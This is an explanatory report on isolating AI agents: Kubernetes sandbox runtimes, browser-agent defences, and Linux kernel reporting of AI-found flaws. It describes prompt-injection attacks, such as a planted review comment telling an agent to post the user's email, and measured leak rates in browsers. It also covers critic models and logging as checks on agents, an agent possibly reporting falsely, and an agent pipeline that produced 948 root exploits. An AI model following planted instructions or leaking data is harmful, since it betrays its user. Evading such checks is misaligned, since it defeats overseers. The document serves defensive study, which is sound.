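The first example in the project's overview doesn't specify a runtime, so a newcomer who copies it will probably get a "sandbox" with no more protection from kernel flaws than any other container. An administrator can prevent this with a separate policy that makes the cluster reject such sandboxes, as Kubernetes demonstrates. One reason to leave the runtime optional is that a research notebook running trusted code may not need a stronger barrier, and some clusters can't provide one. But for something called a sandbox, the safer default would be to reject any configuration that doesn't specify a runtime.

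Google Cloud built the project on gVisor, its own open-source runtime, and added support for Kata Containers. According to *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025), the team chose these runtimes because they were popular and had strong communities. They put the barrier in different places, so they handle a request to open a file differently.

In an ordinary container, a program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which all the containers share. gVisor puts a second kernel in between, an ordinary program on the host that does much of the work of Linux itself. When the sandboxed program tries to open a file, for example, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it in its own code. gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some work, but it uses a much smaller set of system calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest. An attacker would normally have to find a flaw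 in gVisor and then another in the host's kernel that can be reached through the permitted calls.

Kata Containers starts a lightweight virtual machine for each pod, with a real Linux kernel inside. That kernel handles requests such as opening a file, and the host is involved only when data passes through a virtual disk or network device. Hypervisors have flaws too, so the isolation isn't absolute.

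gVisor makes each system call slower, which hardly affects a long calculation but can noticeably delay a build that opens thousands of small files. With Kata, system calls run at close to normal speed, but each pod needs extra memory and startup time because it runs its own kernel. Kata also needs hardware support for virtualization. Many Kubernetes clusters run on rented virtual machines, and cloud providers allow only some of these to run another virtual machine inside them.

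gVisor is more likely to break unusual programs, because it reimplements Linux and leaves parts out. Debuggers and monitoring tools that depend on details of the kernel are typical casualties. Kata runs a real kernel, so programs tend to work, but a pod that expects direct use of the host's devices or network may not.

Kubernetes developers often test a program in a pod by forwarding a port from a laptop directly to the pod. According to the Python client's instructions, this fails with both runtimes in one of the client's connection modes, because the program listens inside a separate kernel and Kubernetes tries to connect outside it. The developer has to connect through the project's router instead.

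For most coding agents, gVisor seems a reasonable first choice where nested virtual machines are unavailable, and Kata seems a reasonable one where builds are heavy or customers don't trust one another.

### Assumptions that agents break

On OpenInfra Live in early 2026, four engineers discussed the problems with running agents in ordinary containers. They were Kuo of Google, Kata Containers founder Xu Wang of Ant Group, and Zvonko Kaiser and Hema Bontha of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Superuser, the magazine of the open-source community that hosts Kata, published an account in April.

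Container security assumes that administrators know what a program will do. Kaiser said that an ordinary service has a "static profile", meaning that administrators know which databases and other services it contacts. An agent has no such profile, so administrators have to limit it from outside.

Sharing a kernel also assumes that the code in the containers is mostly trustworthy. Wang pointed out that nobody can vouch for code that a model has just written, and compared it to the unknown code that public clouds run for their customers. Kaiser extended the argument to all software, citing the XZ incident, in which someone hid a backdoor in a widely used compression tool. He concluded that anything less than fully trusted should run in a sandbox. His reasoning is a good argument for stronger isolation, but it weakens the claim that agents are a special case.

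Kuo and Kaiser disagreed about which agents need more isolation than a standard container provides. Kuo thought a standard container may be enough for an agent that only summarizes text, and would reserve the stronger barrier for agents that run code or otherwise affect the outside world. Kaiser replied, in effect, that even a summarizer can be compromised by prompt injection or a poisoned memory. Kuo's rule seems more useful, because a virtual machine protects the host's kernel, which an agent without tools can hardly attack, and does nothing to correct a poisoned memory.

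Logging is also difficult, because operators usually collect the messages that a program writes about itself, and Kaiser doubted that anyone should rely on an agent to report truthfully what it is doing. Kuo's answer was to record events from outside the sandbox, and Agent Sandbox can trace when a sandbox starts, stops or is reassigned. Such a trace is hard for the agent to falsify, but it contains much less detail than the agent's own messages and wouldn't by itself show which file the agent read or why.

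Bontha worried about "sleeping" agents, whose stored memories influence what they do much later. He thinks of an agent as something a company deploys, runs and then kills, and he praised Kata for leaving nothing in memory for the next agent to find. That is sound practice, but SIG Apps designed the Sandbox object for agents that keep their files for weeks. If a planted sentence leads the agent to save a harmful note on its disk, the note will still be there when the agent resumes. A company can avoid this by giving every task a new sandbox, but the agent then loses its accumulated work.

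An audience member asked how to give a sandboxed agent private data. Kaiser answered that Kata protects the host from the agent but leaves the agent's memory readable to whoever runs the machine. He recommended confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's owner, such as a cloud provider, can't read it. The agent still has to see the data unencrypted to use it, and could send it to the wrong place.

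The panel readily agreed on Kata as the answer, which is unsurprising given its members and host. Their account of the shared kernel is still persuasive, and it also applies to gVisor. They said less about what an agent should be able to do once it is inside the sandbox.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

The planted sentence can't lead the online coding agent to the SSH key, because the key is still on the developer's own computer. But the developer also wants the agent to upload its changes to GitHub, which requires a token.

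Agent Sandbox has no settled place for the token. If the administrator puts it in the template, every sandbox in the pool contains the same token and all the customers share it. If the claim supplies it as an environment variable, each customer can have a different token, but the sandbox has to start cold. The dispatcher could instead send the token after the claim succeeds, which would allow a different token for each customer without a cold start. The agent can read the token in all three cases.

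The default network rules block internal addresses, so a hijacked agent can't easily explore the company's own systems. But they leave the public internet open, and the agent could send the token to an attacker's server. The project's hardened template allows only DNS lookups, which would also stop the agent from reaching GitHub. A rule that allows GitHub but blocks other sites is awkward to write, because standard Kubernetes network rules use address ranges and ports, not website names. An administrator can turn off the built-in rules and use a tool such as Cilium, which can filter by name.

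Other products keep credentials out of the sandbox or limit what they can access. Docker runs agents in microVM sandboxes, and a proxy on the host adds authentication to their outgoing requests. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* gives an agent tokens that work only for the stored files its owner has attached. A company could build either arrangement around Agent Sandbox, but the project doesn't require one, and its isolation is the same even when the sandbox contains a powerful token.

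As with the package server, the agent could still misuse a token even though it can't steal it, for example by deleting a branch or uploading a malicious change. A token for a single repository would limit the damage to that repository.

Agent Sandbox's developers are also exploring "dual user/sandbox identities", which could let an outside service check the identities of both the user and the agent. For now, a claim can attach a customer's identifier to the pod, and the program running in the pod can use it to reject requests from other customers. This check limits who can give the agent work, but it doesn't stop the agent from following a planted instruction.

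## How browsers limit what an agent may read and do

A browser agent usually starts with much more access than an agent limited to what somebody has put in a container, because it reads pages, clicks and types in a browser where the user may already be logged in to email, a bank and several shops. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the agents in seven browsers and found that all the agents could work with pages as the logged-in user sees them (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026).

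### An agent between two sites

The browser's same-origin policy bars scripts on one site from reading another site's pages. It doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab and pasting it into another, since the person presumably means to do so. An agent works automatically, like a script, but can read whatever the user can. If it reads an account number on a bank's page, the number stays in its message list, and the agent can later type it into a form on a different site. The policy doesn't apply because no script has read another site's page.

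*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers built imitation pages containing private data, such as bank accounts, emails and pharmacy orders, and others where a leak would do harm, such as Reddit threads and Google Forms. The agent first did an ordinary task with the private data, then another on a page where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that data. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly what the instruction asked for. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Perplexity's Comet leaked about as often with each of three models. The study did not include Chrome.

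Some leaks happened without an attacker. A web page can contain a frame, which displays part of another site. When the researchers asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise such a page in a text box on the same page, it copied the framed site's data into the box every time. The agent leaked nothing when it visited two ordinary pages without frames, one after the other, with nothing planted in them.

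### Chrome's layers

Google launched Chrome's agent, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). It had published the security design in December. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes these steps:

1. A Gemini model called the planner reads the page and proposes the next action. Google has trained it on known attacks and directs it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. Parker accepts that it remains vulnerable, because it has to read untrusted text.

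2. A classifier checks every page for text that tries to turn the agent against the user's goal. If it finds any, Chrome blocks actions based on that content.

3. Chrome keeps two lists of sites for each task, called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read pages from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't send the model content from any other origin, including a frame inside a permitted page.

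4. If the planner wants to visit a new site, a gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. It does not read any web content. If it approves, Chrome adds the origin and opens the page. The same check applies when a page tries to send the agent elsewhere. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can itself carry private data.

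5. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

6. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. The agent should also stop before a purchase, a message or another action with serious consequences.

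Some of these checks are fixed rules, while others depend on a model's judgement:

| Check | What decides |
|---|---|
| Planner prefers the user's instructions | Model |
| Classifier looks for planted instructions | Model |
| An origin is relevant to the task | Model |
| Agent stays within the approved origins | Fixed rule |
| Model-written addresses are known and public | Fixed rule |
| Critic approves the action | Model |
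| User confirms a visit to a listed sensitive site | Fixed rule |
| User confirms use of a saved password | Apparently a fixed rule |
| User confirms a purchase or message | Model, at least in part |

Chrome can enforce the origin sets mechanically, but a model chooses what goes into them, so a wrong choice makes the enforcement useless. Parker also does not guarantee the last confirmation, writing only that the agent "will try to pause".

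Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Google offered researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the boundaries. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), the offer covers planted instructions that make the agent act without confirmation, that send out sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to approve, or that get past a defence that should have stopped them.

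### Buying a kettle

Suppose a user who is logged in to webmail asks Chrome's agent to find a well-reviewed kettle for under $50 and put it in the basket at their usual shop. Under the full design, the review site should go into the read-only set, because the agent only needs its text. The shop should go into the read-writable set. The webmail site and the review page's ad network belong in neither set.

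Someone has posted a comment on the review page telling AI agents to fetch the reader's latest email and post it as a reply. The classifier may recognise the attack, but Parker says it cannot catch everything. If the planner follows the comment's instructions, it proposes opening the webmail site. The gating function should block this, since buying a kettle has nothing to do with email. The function never receives the comment's text, so the comment cannot instruct it directly.

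The attack is harder to stop if the user also asked the agent to use a discount code that the shop had emailed. Reading the user's mail is then part of the task, so the gating function would be right to allow it. When the planner tries to post the message as a reply, the fixed rule should block it because the review site is read-only. But the first version had no read-only set, and if it treated every site the agent visited as read-writable, the rule would have allowed the reply. Then either the critic would have to reject the reply because posting an email on a review site doesn't help anyone buy a kettle, or the agent would have to pause before posting.

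None of these layers would reliably stop a comment that persuades the agent to choose a worse kettle for $48, because the shop is an approved site and the price is within the limit. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion of this problem at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. One participant pointed out that people have different weaknesses, but millions of users may share one agent, so a sales trick that works on it could affect them all. Another replied that overpaying for a sweater is less frightening than a shop being able to read your email. That order of priorities is sensible, but users must still check what the agent has chosen.

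### Whether one model can guard another

Google built the critic with Gemini, the same family of models as the planner, so the two may make the same mistakes. If the planner wrongly classifies an action as helping with the task, the critic may do the same.

Google answers that the critic, unlike the planner, does not read the page, so an attacker cannot address it in the same way, and that it only has to approve or reject one action. Parker claims that it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". A hijacked planner could still influence it indirectly, because the critic judges a description of an action that the planner has chosen. Brave, whose browser has a similar checker, admits that a malicious page can manipulate the first model into producing output that attacks the second. Chrome's critic should be less exposed to this attack, because it receives only information about the action,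 while Brave's checker receives the first model's response.

Keeping the critic away from the page does not prevent errors that the models share for other reasons. It may also cause new errors, since a critic that can't read the page has less evidence about what a button does. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic misses a harmful action. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have similar doubts about the origin sets, because it is unclear how Chrome decides whether a site is relevant or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

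Google's better answer is that Chrome does not rely on the critic alone. In the W3C discussion, one participant proposed a fixed "outer envelope", such as a set of sites on which the agent may act, with model-based defences inside it. Chrome's origin sets are similar, but a model helps decide what they include. The user could instead name the sites at the start, but would have to know which ones the task needs.

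*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the same arrangement in August 2026, with Chrome using the critic, limiting the agent to relevant origins and asking for approval before high-stakes actions. Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background. Companies can apply their data-loss rules to agents, and an agent cannot access data that the employee using it isn't authorised to use. The top bounty was still $20,000. Berschadski writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. This claim is more confident than anything in Parker's account, and Berschadski gives no test results to support it.

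### Old flaws and stricter rules

The security company Trail of Bits published a broader analysis in January 2026, based on its tests of several browsers. It did not name them because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides a typical browser agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state
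- third-party servers, including those that run the model
- the websites the user visits, each of which should be separate from the others
- the wider internet, including sites and documents that attackers control

Every agent tool moves data between these zones. A tool may bring untrusted text or private data into the chat, use the chat to change something on a website, or send part of the chat to the internet. Each movement carries some risk, but combinations of them cause the worst results. Trail of Bits found that missing isolation allowed attacks that ranged from producing false answers to leaking private data between sites.

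The company compares these flaws to two that web developers have fought for decades. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs as if it belonged to a trusted site. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's login attached. Planted text can have much the same effects through an agent, even when the sites have fixed both problems.

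For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser environment without the user's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. It also suggests replacing broad tools with narrow ones, such as one that works only with Gmail, and showing users the exact text that goes to the model. It concedes that few people would read a long document before approving it.

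Its main long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would record the origin of every page and attachment that enters the chat. An agent with no recorded origins could contact any site. An agent with one origin could contact only that site, and an agent with two or more could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced it. The rule needs no model to judge relevance, but it would also stop the kettle purchase, because the agent could not contact the shop once it had loaded the review page.

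Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, lets the user decide instead. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter that text on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. In their tests, SOPGuard cut the leak rate to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%, without making the agent significantly worse at its tasks.

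SOPGuard seems the best supported of these proposals, because the researchers built it into a working browser and tested it. But like other approval prompts, it depends on users reading each question, and there could be many. In the kettle example, the product's name comes from the review site, so even typing it into the shop's search box would trigger a prompt.

Trail of Bits also points to CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. One model plans using only the user's request, while another, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, but Chrome hasn't adopted CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted text, since its planner reads web pages.

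An agent's behaviour may leak private information even when the browser controls copied text. *AgentTell* (2026) tests whether a site can infer private facts from the choices an agent makes during an ordinary task, with no planted instruction and the same-origin policy intact. For example, an agent that has seen a user's diabetes prescription might pick sugar-free products at a shop, and the shop could then guess why. The user might want the agent to choose that way, so blocking the choice would be a poor remedy.

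### What other browsers allow

Browser makers disagree about how much an agent should be able to do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the products below in late January and early February 2026:

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
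| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |

The Chrome result appears to conflict with Google's published design, in which the model doesn't receive frames from unrelated sites. This could be because the first version had only one of the two origin sets, or because the planner may use pages the user has explicitly shared. The researchers also asked for summaries of simple test pages, not long shopping tasks. Still, Chrome users in February could not count on the agent to ignore a frame just because it came from another site.

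Mozilla's Firefox was the most restrictive. Its "Summarize page" button gave the model only the page's main text, copied into a prompt that the user could read. This left little to exploit for an attacker who planted instructions in the page, but it also prevented the agent from doing tasks such as booking a flight. Microsoft's Edge let Copilot read several tabs without asking, but Copilot could not click or type in them.

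Brave was just as limited in the test, but its separate AI browsing feature was not yet in the stable release. Since May 2026, users of all Brave's release channels have been able to turn it on through an experimental setting. The feature runs in a new browser profile that does not share cookies or logins with the user's normal one, so a hijacked agent has no access to the webmail account unless the user logs in again in the new profile. This separation is close to Trail of Bits' first recommendation and protects existing accounts better than a critic would, but it makes many useful tasks less convenient. The agent also cannot open browser settings, unencrypted pages or sites that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged.

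Brave asks users for permission only when its checker flags an action as misaligned, so they get no prompt if the checker misses an attack. It decided against asking at each site to keep users from ignoring the prompts.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that one site could obtain another site's data through the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers note that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will remain a problem for models. Its reason for declining the report is therefore strange, since a company that expects some injections to succeed needs to consider what happens afterwards. The researchers described the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful.

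Perplexity's experience suggests that patching individual attacks is not enough. In 2025 Brave reported that text planted on a web page could redirect the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. According to Willison, Perplexity's attempted fixes later failed.

Claude for Chrome worried Roesner and Kohlbrenner most. It is an Anthropic browser extension that can access every site and run its own code inside pages. Extensions can also threaten agents. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Checks on websites would be a poor defence against extensions that the user has installed.

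In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their project website, which they updated in April, they give the slightly milder advice to be cautious, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. That advice seems reasonable for anyone whose browser is logged in to a bank. However, the results are ten months old, and Brave at least now offers an agent that can act.

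### Standards for sites and agents

Websites could help by marking sensitive or untrusted content, but participants in the W3C discussion saw problems with this. A malicious site could add misleading marks. A publisher that dislikes AI could mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. An agent that helps a blind user might have to ignore a "sensitive" mark to do its job. Sites that can recognise agents could charge them higher prices. One participant wanted browsers to treat the agent as a separate party, so that the deterministic browser could enforce rules on the unpredictable agent.

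In October 2026, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group set out general duties for user agents in *User Agents* (2026). This long-standing term covers browsers and other software that deals with websites on a person's behalf, including AI systems that perform actions for users. Under the document, such software has a duty to protect its user and to be honest and loyal to them, even when its maker's interests differ. When it acts out of the user's sight, it should show which sources it relied on, what it did and what happened. Chrome's work log, which lists the agent's steps, is an attempt at this. The document is a Group Note, which the W3C and its members do not formally endorse, and it does not specify an origin policy for agents.

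A more concrete proposal, WebMCP, lets a site offer functions that agents can call directly. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, explains the process:

1. The page registers a function, such as "add to basket", with a description and the format of its inputs.
2. The agent asks the browser which functions the page offers.
3. The agent requests one and supplies the inputs, such as a product number.
4. The browser runs the function inside the page, with the user's login.

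*WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) argues that the browser can enforce web security policies because it stands between the page and the agent. A request to add product 4172 to the basket should also be easier to check than a click at a screen position. But the site writes both the function's description and its code, so a function described as "add to basket" could do something else. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning in Chrome's guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through WebMCP tools.

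On February 9, 2026, Jones (2026) complained on a W3C security mailing list that the security section of WebMCP's introductory document still said only that there were issues to consider and that contributions were welcome. Johann Hofmann, who had co-chaired the W3C discussion, replied in blink-dev's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026), a thread on the Chrome developers' mailing list. He agreed that there was "a lot we have to get right here" and said the team was working with Chrome's security staff and discussing these questions in meetings every two weeks.

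Chrome now offers WebMCP through an origin trial, in which websites sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors. In September, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported it and that Edge offered it behind an experimental setting. By December, Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) included instructions for joining an Edge trial. WebMCP is still a draft from a W3C community group and not on the W3C's formal standards track.

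Notes from a W3C Community Group warn that widespread adoption could make WebMCP's current design effectively permanent. Kernel developers face the same risk when they add a system call, but browser developers can change a design more easily during a trial. WebMCP's developers have already removed several functions and moved the whole interface to a different part of the page's programming environment, so sites that adopted it early had to rewrite their code.

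## How Linux maintainers handle bug reports and patches made with AI

Landlock, seccomp and containers all rely on the host's kernel to enforce their limits, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat any of them. In 2026, people using AI tools began finding flaws in Linux much faster than before. Fixing these flaws makes the kernel safer, but someone has to check each report and review each patch, and so far AI seems to have added more of this work than it has removed.

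### Nearly 2,000 fixed flaws per release

On August 28, 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart from a forthcoming talk showing how many CVEs (numbered records in the public catalogue of security flaws) each release had fixed. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 each on average, Linux 7.0 more than 1,000, and Linux 7.2 more than 1,500. The 2,000 in the headlines was a projection for Linux 7.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 1,500 fixes per release is more than 20 a day.

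The chart counts fixed flaws, as Kroah-Hartman confirmed when asked, so it doesn't show that Linux has become three times as dangerous. He also joked that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs in recent months. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and AI tools can search parts of it that people rarely reread. Several recent records for Intel's graphics driver credit AI-assisted analysis, and Intel's security staff confirmed those bugs.

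The count is also high because of how kernel developers assign CVEs. The Linux kernel documentation describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A developer fixes a bug in the main version of Linux, and the stable maintainers copy the fix into the versions that most people run.

2. A small team looks through the copied fixes for any that could affect security.

3. The team gives each of these a CVE number. A bug that nobody has fixed doesn't normally get one.

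The team does not require proof that an attacker could use a bug before assigning it a number. Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often unclear when the developer fixes it, so the team assigns a number whenever it is in doubt. The count therefore rises when developers fix more bugs.

In July, *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) sorted 481 CVE records from a little over three weeks by severity and by how many real systems they exposed. Sultan concluded that, in general, none justified an emergency patch. A few were urgent for particular setups, mostly servers that run virtual machines for people the owner doesn't trust, and one flaw could let a virtual machine take over its host. This is one analyst's assessment, but it fits the way CVE numbers are assigned. Treating all 481 as emergencies would waste a lot of effort, but ignoring them all could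 leave a cloud provider exposed to a serious flaw.

### OpenAI's 948 flaws

OpenAI's results are more worrying than the CVE counts because the company showed that the flaws it found could be exploited. In October 2026, it used an unreleased cybersecurity model to search the Linux kernel for flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that the model found 948 separate flaws that let an ordinary user become root, the administrator. A hijacked agent running under a developer's account starts with the same access as that ordinary user.

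The work passed through several groups of agents, as described by Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*:

1. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth auditing.

2. Analyst agents read those parts closely and flagged suspicious logic.

3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to reproduce each suspected flaw.

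4. Exploit agents tested whether the flaw really gave an ordinary user root access when the system's normal defences were on.

5. The system drafted a candidate patch, which a person would review before it went to the kernel's maintainers.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

| Result | Number |
|---|---:|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
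| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents failed to reproduce a quarter of the suspected flaws, and about a fifth of the exploits duplicated others. OpenAI's system removed these cases itself. If someone with a cheaper set-up sends every suspected flaw straight to the maintainers, the maintainers have to do the same sorting by hand.

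*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. In July, OpenAI had done the same with its GPT-5.6 Sol model and found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The price per flaw fell by more than half in three months, even though kernel developers had been fixing bugs the whole time. These prices don't include the time people spend checking results and reviewing patches, which probably isn't falling nearly as fast.

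OpenAI tested the exploits on a standard Linux distribution, so the results do not show how many of the 948 flaws a program could reach through a strict seccomp filter, or from inside gVisor or a virtual machine with its own kernel. The number is probably much smaller, since each of these exposes less of the host's kernel. For agents in ordinary containers, the results strengthen the OpenInfra panel engineers' case against sharing a kernel with untrusted code.

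A generated patch protects nobody until a maintainer accepts it, but some headlines, such as *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), gave the impression that the flaws were gone. When OpenAI finished its run and analysis after ten days, the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, 545 flaws, or 57%, were in none of the three.

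Maintainers patched 61 of the flaws in ten days, according to OpenAI's report. That is quick for a project where a patch can go through many rounds of review, though some of the credit belongs to developers who had found the same bugs independently. At that pace, patching the whole batch would take about five months, and another run could easily produce a new batch before then.

OpenAI sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious, and is handling the rest through a programme it runs with partners. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before any maintainer sees it. OpenAI says this is needed because its models also produce many false positives and maintainers already have an overwhelming backlog.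 The programme began before the October run. The agents in that run did more of the checking themselves, but OpenAI still had people do the last step.

### Reporting a bug found with AI

Most people who find a kernel flaw don't have Trail of Bits to check their work. Many sent their findings to the kernel's security team, a small group that receives private reports through a mailing list. Traditionally, such a report began an embargo, during which everyone involved kept the bug private until a fix was ready.

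By spring 2026 the list was getting too much mail, and Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, began to revise the guide to reporting security bugs. In the patch *do not systematically Cc the security team*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that the team was handling far more messages than necessary because of automated reports. Most maintainers handled reports well by themselves, so he suggested copying in the team only when a report had few recipients or came from someone new.

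The first rule about AI came with Linux 7.1. Under it, reporters should treat bugs found with AI as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. In November, Torvalds merged 14 more patches by Tarreau for 7.4-rc5, the fifth test version of Linux 7.4. They mostly tidied up six months of small edits, according to Rudra's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026). Tarreau had also noticed that two other kernel documents listed the security list's address, which may explain why so many reporters had clearly never read the guide. He removed the address from both.

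Someone whose agent has found a kernel bug should now do the following:

1. Check the finding. The reporter should keep to facts that others can verify and test the reproducer, which is the code or steps that trigger the bug. If the tool cannot produce a working one, the guide warns that the report may well be wrong.

2. Prepare a fix, if possible, and test it. The patch should name the earlier change that introduced the bug.

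3. Post the fix to the public mailing list, like any other patch. The description explains what was wrong but leaves out how an attacker could use it.

4. Send the report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers of the affected code, with a pointer to the public patch so that they can match the two. The report must be in plain text and give exact kernel versions. Maintainers will not process one that mentions only the "latest mainline".

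5. Send a first report alone, with a copy to the security team. A new reporter should hold back any others until someone confirms that the first is in good shape, and may otherwise get no reply at all.

6. Answer questions within 7 days, because the maintainers will probably drop a report that goes unanswered for longer. A reporter who hears nothing for a week can send the report again, marked as a repeat, with the security team copied in.

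Step 5, which makes the reporter wait before sending more reports, is likely to save the most time. An agent can produce fifty reports in an afternoon, and if they all lack a version number, fifty maintainers might have to write the same reply. With the wait, only one maintainer has to explain the mistake.

Under an older version of the Linux kernel's *security bugs* document, reporters were supposed to mention that a reproducer existed and let the maintainers ask for it. Step 4 now has them send it at the start, which saves a round of email and quickly exposes reports that lack a working reproducer.

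The private list still exists for other bugs. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the conditions for using it: the bug should be urgent and easy to exploit, give attackers abilities they shouldn't have on a properly configured system, and threaten many users. Anyone unsure should still report privately, because the team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability". A bug needs no private report if it is in a file that has a single maintainer and hasn't changed for over a year, as with drivers for very old hardware.

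Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a command-line tool that programs use to transfer data over the internet. He ended cash rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026, after people had sent in large numbers of worthless AI-written ones. This removed a reason to send such reports without restricting anyone who had found a real bug. The Linux kernel's developers don't pay for security reports, so they had to change the procedure instead.

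### Whether secrecy still helps

An embargo is useful only if attackers don't already know about the bug. According to the guide, the security team has found that bugs discovered with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." This is plausible because many people are running the same few models on the same public code. If several researchers find a bug at once, an attacker with the same tools may well find it too, in which case keeping the fix private mainly delays it.

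If two researchers' agents find the same bug in a network driver on the same morning, and both researchers report it privately under an embargo, neither knows about the other's report. The maintainer has to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same bug, and then answer both. If the first researcher posts a fix publicly instead, the second can find it and doesn't need to report anything. Other developers can also test and improve the patch. A fix sent privately misses the automated tests that several parts of the kernel run on public patches, and it still has to go to the public list afterward.

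Torvalds (2026) had proposed a blunter rule in May, in a reply to *explain what is and is not a security bug*: "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". He argued that a bug somebody finds with more or less standard AI tools is practically by definition not secret. He admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him.

A developer in the same discussion answered that this was "only 99.9% true". The developer had used AI tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, and thought that how a person works with the tool matters a lot and that luck matters even more. Another participant suggested that anyone who had built a complete exploit should report the bug privately, and everyone else should report publicly.

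The current rule, which makes the fix public and keeps the code that triggers the bug private, seems a better compromise than the suggestion to send every bug with a working exploit to a private list. The suggestion has some appeal because a working exploit is good evidence of danger, but agents have made exploits easy to produce. All 948 of OpenAI's flaws came with one, so the suggested rule would have sent them all to a list that was already overloaded.

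OpenAI's run allows a rough check on the claim that AI-found bugs are already known. Developers had fixed, were patching or were discussing in public about 43% of the flaws it found. This overlap is striking because nobody outside the company could use the model, although some of the discussion may have been about OpenAI's own reports. There was no public sign that anyone else had found the rest. OpenAI also says that a sample of its exploits included at least ten techniques new to the outside experts it consulted, but it has kept the details private.

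Torvalds's argument was about standard tools, which don't include unreleased models, but the published rule doesn't distinguish between the two. A lab with a better model than everyone else may be the only one that knows about some flaws, at least for a few months until rivals catch up, and a short embargo on those flaws could still protect people. The rule is easier to justify for the many more reporters who use the same commercial models as everybody else.

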